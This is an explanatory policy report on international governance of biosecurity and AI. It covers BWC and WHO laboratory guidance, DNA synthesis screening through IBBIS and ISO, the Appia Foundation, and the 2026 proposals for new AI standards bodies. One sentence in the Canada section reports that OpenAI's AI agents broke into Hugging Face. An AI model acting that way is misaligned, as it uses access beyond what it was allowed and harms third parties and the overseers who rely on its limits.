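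### Kazakhstan's agency

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety at the UN General Assembly in 2020. The Soviet Union had built one of its largest anthrax plants at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan. The proposal has since gone through several versions, and Kazakhstan has drafted elements of a statute. In 2024 it replaced "safety" with "security" in the agency's name to better describe the agency's intended work. That December the General Assembly encouraged the working group to consider the idea.

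Governments disagree about whom such an agency would answer to. Russia suggested in 2024 that it could support one that reported to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other delegations wanted an independent body answerable to the convention's parties.

At the same session the Biden administration, in its last weeks, proposed an organisation that would cost about half as much as the OPCW, or roughly twenty times the BWC's present budget. Its staff would make compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories instead of routine inspections. Sweden and Italy said they would prefer a smaller organisation. A year later the Trump administration was instead promoting the use of AI to verify compliance.

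Money is an obstacle to all these plans, since the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention struggle to pay for its four staff. But the OPCW's members pay far more for an organisation whose inspections they wanted. Governments might fund a biological weapons body as well if they agreed on what its staff should inspect.

### WHO's guidance on laboratories

WHO's staff can publish technical guidance without asking 190 governments to agree on each sentence. The best-known example is the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, first published in 1983. WHO staff and outside specialists wrote the fourth edition, published in December 2020.

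Earlier editions of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual described four biosafety levels, from a basic teaching laboratory to one where staff wear sealed suits. Many laboratories treated a germ's risk group as if it determined the level they needed. Under the fourth edition, they are meant to assess the work, including the procedure and the skill of the staff. Most laboratories need only a set of core precautions, and riskier work calls for extra ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, WHO advised much stricter containment for growing the virus than for routine testing of patients' samples. The change helps poorer countries, which might otherwise spend scarce money on ventilation systems they cannot maintain.

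The manual is not binding. Many governments have drawn on it for their own rules, but American laboratories mainly use a manual from US health agencies, and the EU has binding rules to protect workers. ISO has published a separate standard on managing biological risk in laboratories. Laboratories still use the four levels every day, so the manual's new approach has spread only partly.

In 2022 WHO published a *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, prepared by its staff with international expert groups. It covers research that could do good but could also be misused, such as experiments that make a virus spread more easily. It advises governments, funders, universities and journals on how to review such work, with checklists and worked examples, and leaves them to decide which experiments to restrict. There is little public evidence of how widely they use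 it. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which compared 195 countries, found that 94 per cent had no national oversight of this kind of research, which shows a clear need for such guidance.

The third text is a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories, which governments wrote themselves and adopted in 2024 at the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing conference. It urges countries to strengthen their laws, training and oversight, and asks WHO to support them. It carries more political weight than a staff manual but is no more binding. Governments that ignore it are not put on a list like FATF's, but more than 100 countries have voluntarily invited outside experts to assess their readiness for epidemics, and these assessments include a score for biosafety and biosecurity.

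WHO's assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out, much like ICAO's standards, but the subjects its constitution lists for this do not include laboratory safety. The assembly can also adopt treaties, which governments must then ratify. The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 includes a duty to manage biological risks in laboratories, but governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Nine rounds of talks had failed to produce the annex (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and the new target is May 2027.

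WHO has closer control over research on the smallpox virus. After the disease was eradicated, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee reviews the research and WHO teams inspect both laboratories. Both host governments agreed to this arrangement, and two laboratories are much easier to supervise than the thousands that handle other dangerous germs.

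### How the Global Fund left WHO

A new biosecurity body could also be hosted by WHO without becoming part of its programmes. It would gain staff and legal cover, but WHO could check its publications and end the arrangement on six months' notice. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had a looser arrangement with WHO and eventually left.

The Global Fund started in 2002 as a Swiss foundation with its own legal personality, but it needed to hire people quickly. Under a services agreement, WHO employed the Fund's staff, ran its payroll and handled much of its administration. This let the Fund begin making grants within months and gave its staff UN salaries, pensions and immunities.

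The arrangement became awkward as the Fund grew. Its staff answered to an executive director whom the Fund's own board appointed, but WHO's rules governed their recruitment, pay and contracts. The board decided to end the agreement, and the Fund became administratively independent on 1 January 2009. It had to set up its own pay scale, pension plan, health insurance and staff rules. In a 2004 agreement, Switzerland had already granted it privileges similar to those of an international organisation.

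The Fund could leave WHO because it had its own legal personality and donors who had promised it almost $10 billion for the next three years. The Financial Stability Board has its own legal personality but no such donor commitments. The partnerships against tuberculosis and malaria relied on WHO's legal personality, so they had to find another host. They moved to UNOPS in 2015 and 2016 respectively.

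### The American withdrawal and WHO's budget

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, and it left a year later without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. It had provided nearly a fifth of WHO's funding. In May 2025 the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026-27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed, and raised their dues by 20 per cent. WHO expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by mid-2026.

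These cuts would also affect any body that WHO hosted, because it would depend on the same personnel and legal offices. The withdrawal also weakens WHO's technical guidance. American government scientists contributed to the fourth edition of the biosafety manual, and the United States has more high-security laboratories than almost any other country. One of the two smallpox laboratories is now in a country outside WHO.

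### Treaty politics or health expertise

The strongest argument for the BWC is that the United States, Russia and China are all parties. It also deals with deliberate misuse, which a health agency can address only in part, and its meetings bring together defence and foreign ministries, which, unlike health ministries, have authority over military laboratories. But the treaty concerns weapons, so an accidental leak from a civilian laboratory does not in itself violate it. Its parties would also have to agree unanimously on every revision of a standard, and for three years objections have kept them from discussing a $2 million budget.

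WHO can revise a manual much faster, and it knows how laboratories work in both poor and rich countries. It is weaker on security because it has no right to enter a laboratory without the government's consent, and governments are unlikely to give it sensitive intelligence. Its advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 reported in June 2025 that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the requested information. Giving WHO a stronger policing role might lead governments to share even less. WHO depends on them to report outbreaks promptly, and they might hesitate if a report could lead to an investigation of their laboratories.

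WHO therefore looks like the better home for standards on accident prevention and routine laboratory security, while the BWC is better placed to deal with state weapons programmes. The two could support each other without merging. For example, a BWC review conference could endorse WHO's guidance, though the dispute over the Tianjin guidelines suggests that even this would take some bargaining.

The UN Security Council could also give the guidance more force. Its resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and to secure the materials that could be used to make them, but does not specify how laboratories should do this. If the Council or its 1540 committee referred governments to WHO's guidance, this would give them a technical standard for meeting a duty that already binds them, as FATF's rules do for terrorist financing.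 Russia, China and the United States could each veto a new resolution, but none would have to rejoin or leave an organisation to support one.

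## Standards bodies started by private organisations: IBBIS for DNA synthesis and Appia for AI

Neither WHO nor the Biological Weapons Convention sets binding rules for the companies that make synthetic DNA. Industry groups and charities have written much of what those companies follow. In 2024 a US non-profit started a specialised organisation for this work in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software, launched the Appia Foundation, a private body for AI, with thirteen companies as its first members.

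### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from a supplier, which builds them from a sequence the biologist sends, rather than making them themselves. In 2002 researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically, which showed that the technology could also help someone make a dangerous germ. Private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse and had written screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

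Synthesis screening checks both the order and the customer. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026). The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. A match often has an innocent explanation, since vaccine researchers also need material from dangerous germs.

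The checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally lose a sale. A supplier that skips them can be cheaper and faster, while everyone benefits from the checks its competitors make. Some companies will therefore not screen voluntarily, for the same reason that companies are slow to adopt other safety standards.

Governments have responded very differently. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes this to the size of each country's market and to informal contacts between officials. According to the paper, New Zealand drafted a law despite its small market because its officials talk regularly to American and British officials, while China and India have large markets but no national policy. Attitudes to technology also matter, since the EU tends to regulate early and Britain has often followed the American approach.

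*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few African countries have clear rules. Governments and suppliers also use different lists of sequences that deserve a closer look. A small company that wants to start screening has to decide which list to follow, often without a biosecurity specialist on staff.

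### The industry's own protocol

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. Members promise to screen sequences and customers under a common protocol, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but the IGSC does not test it again, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC.

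Gammack, whose company screens its orders, calls the result "largely an honor system". The IGSC relies on its members' word, whereas the Basel Committee reviews its members' rules.

The consortium nevertheless includes large Chinese suppliers, among them BGI and Tsingke Biotech, which attest that they screen even though China has no national rule requiring it. Mehta and Hopkins see this as evidence that companies can agree on screening while distrust between Washington and Beijing hampers the sharing of information about suspicious customers.

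### How a US charity started IBBIS

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit in Washington that works on nuclear and biological dangers. With the World Economic Forum, it formed a technical consortium of experts from industry, universities, government and civil society to design a Common Mechanism of screening software and guidance that any supplier could use. NTI planned to launch an organisation in late 2022 to give the tool a permanent home.

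NTI (2024) launched IBBIS in Munich on 15 February 2024, more than a year late, presenting it as an independent organisation with headquarters in Geneva. According to Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, incubation began in 2019 and IBBIS was registered as a Swiss foundation in June 2024. By those dates, IBBIS took about five years to become a legal entity, although most of the technical work went on in the meantime.

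IBBIS is a Swiss foundation, a legal form with no members or shareholders. A board governs the foundation within the purpose its founders wrote into the deed, and a public authority checks that it spends its money on that purpose. No government can vote on what IBBIS publishes or withhold dues from it. The Global Fund took the same legal form in 2002, but with governments on its board and billions of dollars in pledges.

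IBBIS is small, with about ten staff and a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, according to Longterm Wiki. These figures are not from audited accounts, so they are only a rough guide. If spread over three years, the grant would provide $1 million a year, less than half the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, and ten salaries in Geneva would probably use it up. IBBIS must therefore keep finding other donors.

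Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* explains why the charity recommended unrestricted funding for the first three years. A new organisation has to pay for offices, recruitment and lawyers, which donors who fund specific projects seldom want to cover. The charity also trusted the first executive director, Piers Millett, a former deputy head of the convention's support unit who had advised WHO. He knew from the inside how little the existing institutions' staff and mandates allowed them to do.

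NTI has argued publicly that a separate body was needed because governments had not kept up with the technology and no international body had biosecurity governance as its main mission. WHO has many other duties, and the Biological Weapons Convention deals with weapons. Neutrality was another reason. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works at IBBIS, write that the Common Mechanism is based in Switzerland so that nobody would take it for one country's system.

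Speed probably mattered too, though NTI does not put it that way. A body under the convention would have needed the consent of all its parties, and one inside WHO would have had to send its publications through WHO's clearance procedures. Software needs frequent updates, and a committee of 190 governments could not approve each one.

IBBIS gave up public authority in exchange. No state has agreed to follow its recommendations, so it has to rely on persuasion. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025), the slides from a talk by an IBBIS official, lists WHO, the convention's support unit, ISO, the OECD and EU institutions among the organisations IBBIS works with, alongside the IGSC's companies.

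### Free software and a common baseline

*Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) sets out the reasoning behind the Common Mechanism. It identifies four obstacles: screening tools are expensive to develop; checks have to fit the way suppliers already handle orders; practices differ between countries; and benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, remove the supplier from the process. It proposes a shared minimum that any company could meet with free tools and that stricter companies could build on.

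The proposal comes from people involved in building the tool, so it is not an independent test of how well the tool works. But it directly addresses the complaint that screening costs too much. A small firm in Nairobi or Jakarta can install the software, commec, without paying for a licence, and programmers can inspect the code. *Common Mechanism for DNA Synthesis Screening*, an IBBIS FAQ page, adds that the package includes materials for checking customers.

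Even with free software, somebody at the supplier has to judge the matches, telephone the customer and sometimes turn the order down. Zakaria and colleagues would therefore let companies adopt screening in stages, starting with basic checks of sequences and customer identity, then adding records and a named person to handle doubtful orders, and later joining tests that compare their performance with others'. They worry that governments in rich countries will make the most advanced practices a condition of entry, and that suppliers elsewhere will give up. Two of the four work for organisations that offer screening tools, IBBIS and the Swiss-based SecureDNA, but the group's argument resembles FATF's reasons for giving its poorest countries more time.

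A gradual approach could let suppliers at the bottom of the scale advertise that they screen when they do very little, unless somebody checks. IBBIS has no power to inspect companies, and its standards consortium is voluntary.

IBBIS's *International Screening Standards* describes the DNA Screening Standards Consortium as the flagship of IBBIS's standards work. The consortium tries to stop national guidelines from diverging. A separate group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, is working on common definitions of the sequences that should prompt questions. Suppliers need the work of both groups, because two companies can follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions if their lists of these sequences differ.

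### What ISO 20688-2 asks for

In 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, the first international standard with provisions on screening DNA sequences. It covers the production and quality control of synthetic gene fragments, genes and genomes, and most of it concerns whether the customer receives the right molecule in good condition. The draft that ISO put to a final vote between 8 December 2023 and 2 February 2024 has one clause on biosafety and biosecurity, with a general part of less than a page and a part on the screening mechanism (ISO, 2024).

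Peresson describes the standard as an overview of expected screening with "few details". It covers sequence and customer checks, laboratory security and cybersecurity, but applies only to producers of double-stranded DNA. The subject came to ISO through a biotechnology committee mainly concerned with product quality, which helps explain the standard's coverage and level of detail. A company could meet the standard with a fairly thin screening system.

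IBBIS has been writing supplementary guidance for producers and running international workshops to build agreement on what the clause should mean in practice. ISO is now starting to add the missing detail. On 17 June 2026, it registered a preliminary project for a third part, which would cover screening requirements for biosafety and biosecurity and give guidance on how to carry them out (ISO, 2026). National members have yet to approve it as a full project. If they approve it in early 2027 and the work keeps to ISO's default three-year schedule, the third part would appear in 2030.

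### How many suppliers screen

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide can be identified from public information as screening orders, according to IBBIS's map of the industry, which Zakaria and colleagues cite. The true number is probably higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. The map also counts small and large suppliers equally, and large ones commonly screen. The share of orders screened must therefore be well above one in ten, but it can't be calculated from the map.

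In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to pass realistic tests, and honest researchers to still get DNA cheaply and easily. Based on the public count, coverage would have to grow about eightfold in just over three years.

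Monrad and colleagues add the condition that published information should not reveal which suppliers are lax, because that would help customers who intend harm. In banking, by contrast, FATF's lists work because everyone can read them. Under this condition, a body that checked DNA suppliers could publish the names of those that passed, but would have to send the worst results privately to governments.

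### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

American policy has moved furthest. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, but suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

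NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes a policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use a screening system that the standards agency NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run a job only if a verified system has authorised it, except for limited offline use on terms NIST approves. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers itself.

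If a researcher violates the policy, the whole university can lose its eligibility for federal funds for up to five years, so university purchasing offices will probably enforce the policy more strictly than any inspector would. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and a later president can change it. NIST's duties depend on funding. Two bills before Congress, one in each chamber, would go further. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the commerce secretary require gene synthesis providers to carry out screening, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening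 in an open letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American suppliers also support legislation, and suppliers that already pay for screening would benefit from a law that made their rivals pay for it too.

Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering new legislation, and one option was to amend existing laws to add screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

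The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require every business that sells or makes synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen, report suspicious transactions and build screening into benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The EU's rule would then be the broadest of the three, because it would not depend on who funded the research. New Zealand's bill is similarly broad but has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

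### Appia's criteria for AI systems

Several AI standards have already been published, but the Appia Foundation's founders think companies lack an agreed way to show that they meet them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not prescribe a method for assessing risks. The foundation plans to publish specifications in two layers. One will set out what an AI developer or user must do under the applicable standards and laws, and the other will describe how an assessor should judge whether it has done so.

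The French technology site Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel database and the employer's own staff choose the settings. If a rejected applicant asks why, or an auditor asks for evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, it is unclear who should answer. Under Appia's scheme, each company would provide evidence for its own part and pass it to the next, so nobody would have to reassess the model from scratch.

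This would save a lot of repeated work, but the finished product still needs testing even if there is evidence for each component. Companies may be tempted to treat the components' certificates as a substitute for that testing.

### What the Linux Foundation supplies

The Linux Foundation hosts Appia through its Joint Development Foundation, a unit for groups that write technical specifications. Under the Joint Development Foundation's terms for another project, a group needs little to begin. The Joint Development Foundation creates a legal entity for the project as a series, or separate compartment, of a limited liability company it already owns. The project keeps its own name, members, governance and scope of work, and can start without paying anything. It can run its own website and conferences or buy these services from approved vendors.

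Members then sign a common agreement, which matters most for intellectual property. Otherwise, a company could help write a requirement that can only be met by using its patent, then charge everyone who tries to meet it. The agreements for Joint Development Foundation projects set out in advance who owns the text and on what terms members must license such patents. Competitors' lawyers would need months to negotiate these rules from scratch.

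Appia's launch announcement from the Linux Foundation (2026) says the unit also provides experienced support staff and a network for taking specifications to international standards bodies. The Linux Foundation manages any money its projects raise. Unlike WHO, it lets projects make their own decisions on hiring, governance and publications, but it cannot offer tax-free salaries, immunity from lawsuits or a place among international organisations.

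### Who founded Appia and who governs it

The Linux Foundation lists thirteen initial members of Appia. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, and Arm designs chips. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron and Ericsson make industrial or telecoms equipment, and Mastercard handles payments. Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI are the other three. The initial members did not include Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or any Chinese company. The security company OPAQUE (2026) joined in July. Craig Shank is Appia's executive director. Appia has steering, general and contributor members, and in Joint Development Foundation projects the steering members usually set the direction of the work.

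Clubic points out that Appia's founders will write rules they must follow themselves. Some founders also sell services that the rules would create demand for. Nemko assesses products, Naaia sells compliance software and Armilla insures AI systems, which is easier if a recognised test exists. Appia plans an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society, but advisers do not vote. Consultation can bring little influence, as the FSB's regional groups show.

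OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a complement to ISO and government testing institutes. It says OpenAI now takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, where frontier developers used to be largely absent. Their participation gives the committees knowledge they lacked, but it also lets the same few companies argue for the same test in Appia, the Frontier Model Forum and ISO.

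### Donors and members

Appia saved years by taking a compartment in an existing host company, whereas IBBIS had to find a country, a legal form, a board and donors before it could hire people in its own name. This comparison somewhat overstates Appia's advantage, since its founders must have negotiated before the public launch, and setting up a legal entity does not produce a standard. IBBIS released its software within months of opening because the consortium had already been working for years.

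Their funding also differs. Charities fund IBBIS, so it can advise suppliers to turn away business without asking for their consent. But few foundations fund this field, and a change in one donor's priorities could end a programme. Appia's members fund its small secretariat, which they can easily afford and have a commercial reason to keep paying for. But they can leave if the criteria become inconvenient, so the staff have a reason to avoid criteria that a large member would fail.

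Each body gets its expertise from the industry it writes rules for, which is hard to avoid because DNA suppliers know how orders arrive and AI developers know how models behave. IBBIS can balance the suppliers with biosecurity specialists from non-commercial organisations. Appia's members have differing interests, since its assessors and industrial customers, such as Siemens and Mastercard, have some interest in strict tests of the models they buy. But people whom AI systems turn down for a loan or a job are not represented among its members.

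### How a private standard gains public force

Rules for screening DNA orders started with companies and later became government policy. Suppliers screened orders before any government asked them to, and the IGSC wrote its protocol before the 2010 American guidance. Epstein and colleagues describe how industry then wrote that guidance into its own standard. The 2024 framework made screening a condition for spending federal money, and the 2026 policy added tests and penalties. At each stage, officials could rely on suppliers to say what was practical.

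The companies lost control of the text. NIST will now decide which sequences matter and which screening systems pass. IBBIS could lose control in the same way, because American universities will be able to buy from a supplier that uses commec only if NIST verifies commec. The tool, which is neutral and based in Switzerland, would then need the US government's approval to reach the largest market.

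Purchasing rules can spread a standard abroad without a treaty. According to Mehta and Hopkins, American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They argue that a rule for the whole American market could affect roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy covers only federally funded buyers, so its reach is smaller. Its effect also depends on foreign suppliers screening every order once they have the system in place, which nothing obliges them to do.

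A private standard can become an international one through ISO. The third part of ISO 20688 could adopt much of the work of IBBIS and its consortium, and every national member would have a say. The Joint Development Foundation can also submit finished specifications straight to an ISO and IEC vote, much as Ecma did with Microsoft's document format. Two Linux Foundation projects became ISO/IEC standards this way: OpenChain, on complying with open-source licences, in 2020, and SPDX, a format for listing the components of software, in 2021. Both were useful to almost everyone and threatened nobody's product, but a test that some AI models would fail would be harder to get approved.

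European law is less open to such texts, because only the recognised European standards organisations can write standards that carry a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Appia has started work on the Act, and its criteria might help a company organise its evidence, but a regulator could ignore them. The criteria would gain legal weight only if the European bodies adopted them as their own.

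Appia could gain considerable influence without government backing. Mastercard or Siemens could write its criteria into supplier contracts, and an insurer such as Armilla could charge more to cover an unassessed system. These pressures would affect companies that sell to careful buyers, but not developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download or whose customers never ask for proof of compliance.

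## Where a new AI standards body could sit: the proposals of 2026

Besides the "ICAO for AI", five plans for a new international AI body competed for governments' support in 2026. China had proposed one in 2025, and it had a founding treaty by July 2026. The other four were proposed between June and December. None of these four bodies existed by early December, and most of their backers had not said who would house them.

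### The June shutdown and a US-led forum

In the second week of June the Trump administration told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Commerce Department used its export control powers, and officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The episode showed other governments that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to the leading models.

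G7 leaders met days later in Évian, France, and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch on 17 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set global standards for advanced models, Semafor reported. Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, told reporters that democratic countries would write the standards together, and that he hoped the standards would help them keep their access to frontier models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

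Lehane said the countries and companies in the room were coalescing around the idea, but the leaders promised much less in their joint statement. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they agreed to coordinate more closely and to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts study the effects of frontier AI. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions.

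Nobody named a host for Altman's forum. The United States would have unusual power because it would lead the forum and control the access that made joining worthwhile. A forum for democracies would also leave out China.

### Canada's technology stability board

Carney returned to the idea in mid-September. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models, and the heads of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. Carney said a "technology stability board" like the FSB would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

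The FSB is a poor precedent for a board that tests AI models, because it coordinates regulators and does not examine individual banks. Such a board would need engineers, substantial computing power and access to unreleased systems. It could ask the national AI institutes to run the tests, though they have published only three joint exercises so far.

On 3 December Solomon said the matter had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". When reporters asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026). Canada has not named a host either.

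Some governments have made promises that such a board could build on. On 9 November Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies accepted some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and plans to make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The board's supporters could use that year's summit to found it.

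### An institution under the United Nations

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. By late October more than 30 leaders had signed it, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026).

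The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability levels. They did not say what those levels were, who would pay or which part of the UN would be responsible. A body "under the UN" could be a specialised agency with its own treaty, such as ICAO, which has more than 560 posts, a commission inside an existing agency, such as Codex, or a unit in a UN office, such as the four-person unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call and suggested building on existing mechanisms.

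President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its preliminary report in July 2026 surveyed the evidence in seven areas, including the economy, security and child safety. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of all member states with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

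Neither the panel nor the Dialogue sets standards. The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence, according to Brookings' briefing on the summer's summits. Codex's scientists do not vote on its limits for much the same reason. The Dialogue covered four broad themes in two days, which left no time to negotiate a technical text, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

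A future standards body could use the panel as Codex uses its expert committees, though it would have to persuade the General Assembly to extend the panel's three-year term. It would also face a dispute over priorities. The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A UN body answers to governments, so they might push it towards training and equipment and away from limits on frontier models.

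### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the signatories. By 12 August there were 38 founders, none from the G7 or the European Union.

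WAICO is an independent organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary by Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the agreement's terms. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the council, which seeks a consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach one. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI. Members pay annual contributions, and the council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals.

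Equal votes do not give members equal influence over what reaches the council. China provides the headquarters and will probably provide much of the money. The agreement does not limit any one donor's share, nor does it require a public register of donations or a procedure for conflicts of interest. The secretariat must reflect different regions, but its posts need not rotate among them.

WAICO's agreement includes work on common rules and technical standards for AI, but it creates no permanent scientific panel. So far China has mostly offered practical help, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 of them. Some participants in the Brookings discussion said the organisation was for show. That seems too dismissive, since poorer governments have asked for this kind of help and few Western proposals offer it.

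China was the first to ratify the agreement, its foreign ministry announced on 9 November (Yicai, 2026). Russia accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, but many other founders still have to complete their own procedures. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

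### Trager's plan

The most detailed proposal came from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December, cited here in its Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). Trager thinks the United States and China will not soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, so he proposes a standards organisation modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). He thinks governments could build it within months.

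Governments would found the organisation with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, so no parliament would have to ratify anything. Members would then agree on safety standards and put them into national law. The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require outside evaluation of developers' models and allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop them. Members would update the standards soon after new incidents, as FATF did after September 2001.

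The organisation would review countries and leave companies to national regulators. Reviewers would not need to visit AI companies to check whether the United States requires them to report AI incidents, because laws and executive orders are public. The organisation would certify the countries that met the standards and list those that did not.

Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through poorly regulated countries, and they could withhold advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. For example, Trager says the Netherlands could refuse to sell its lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips. Countries that complied would get easier access to models, computing power and trade deals.

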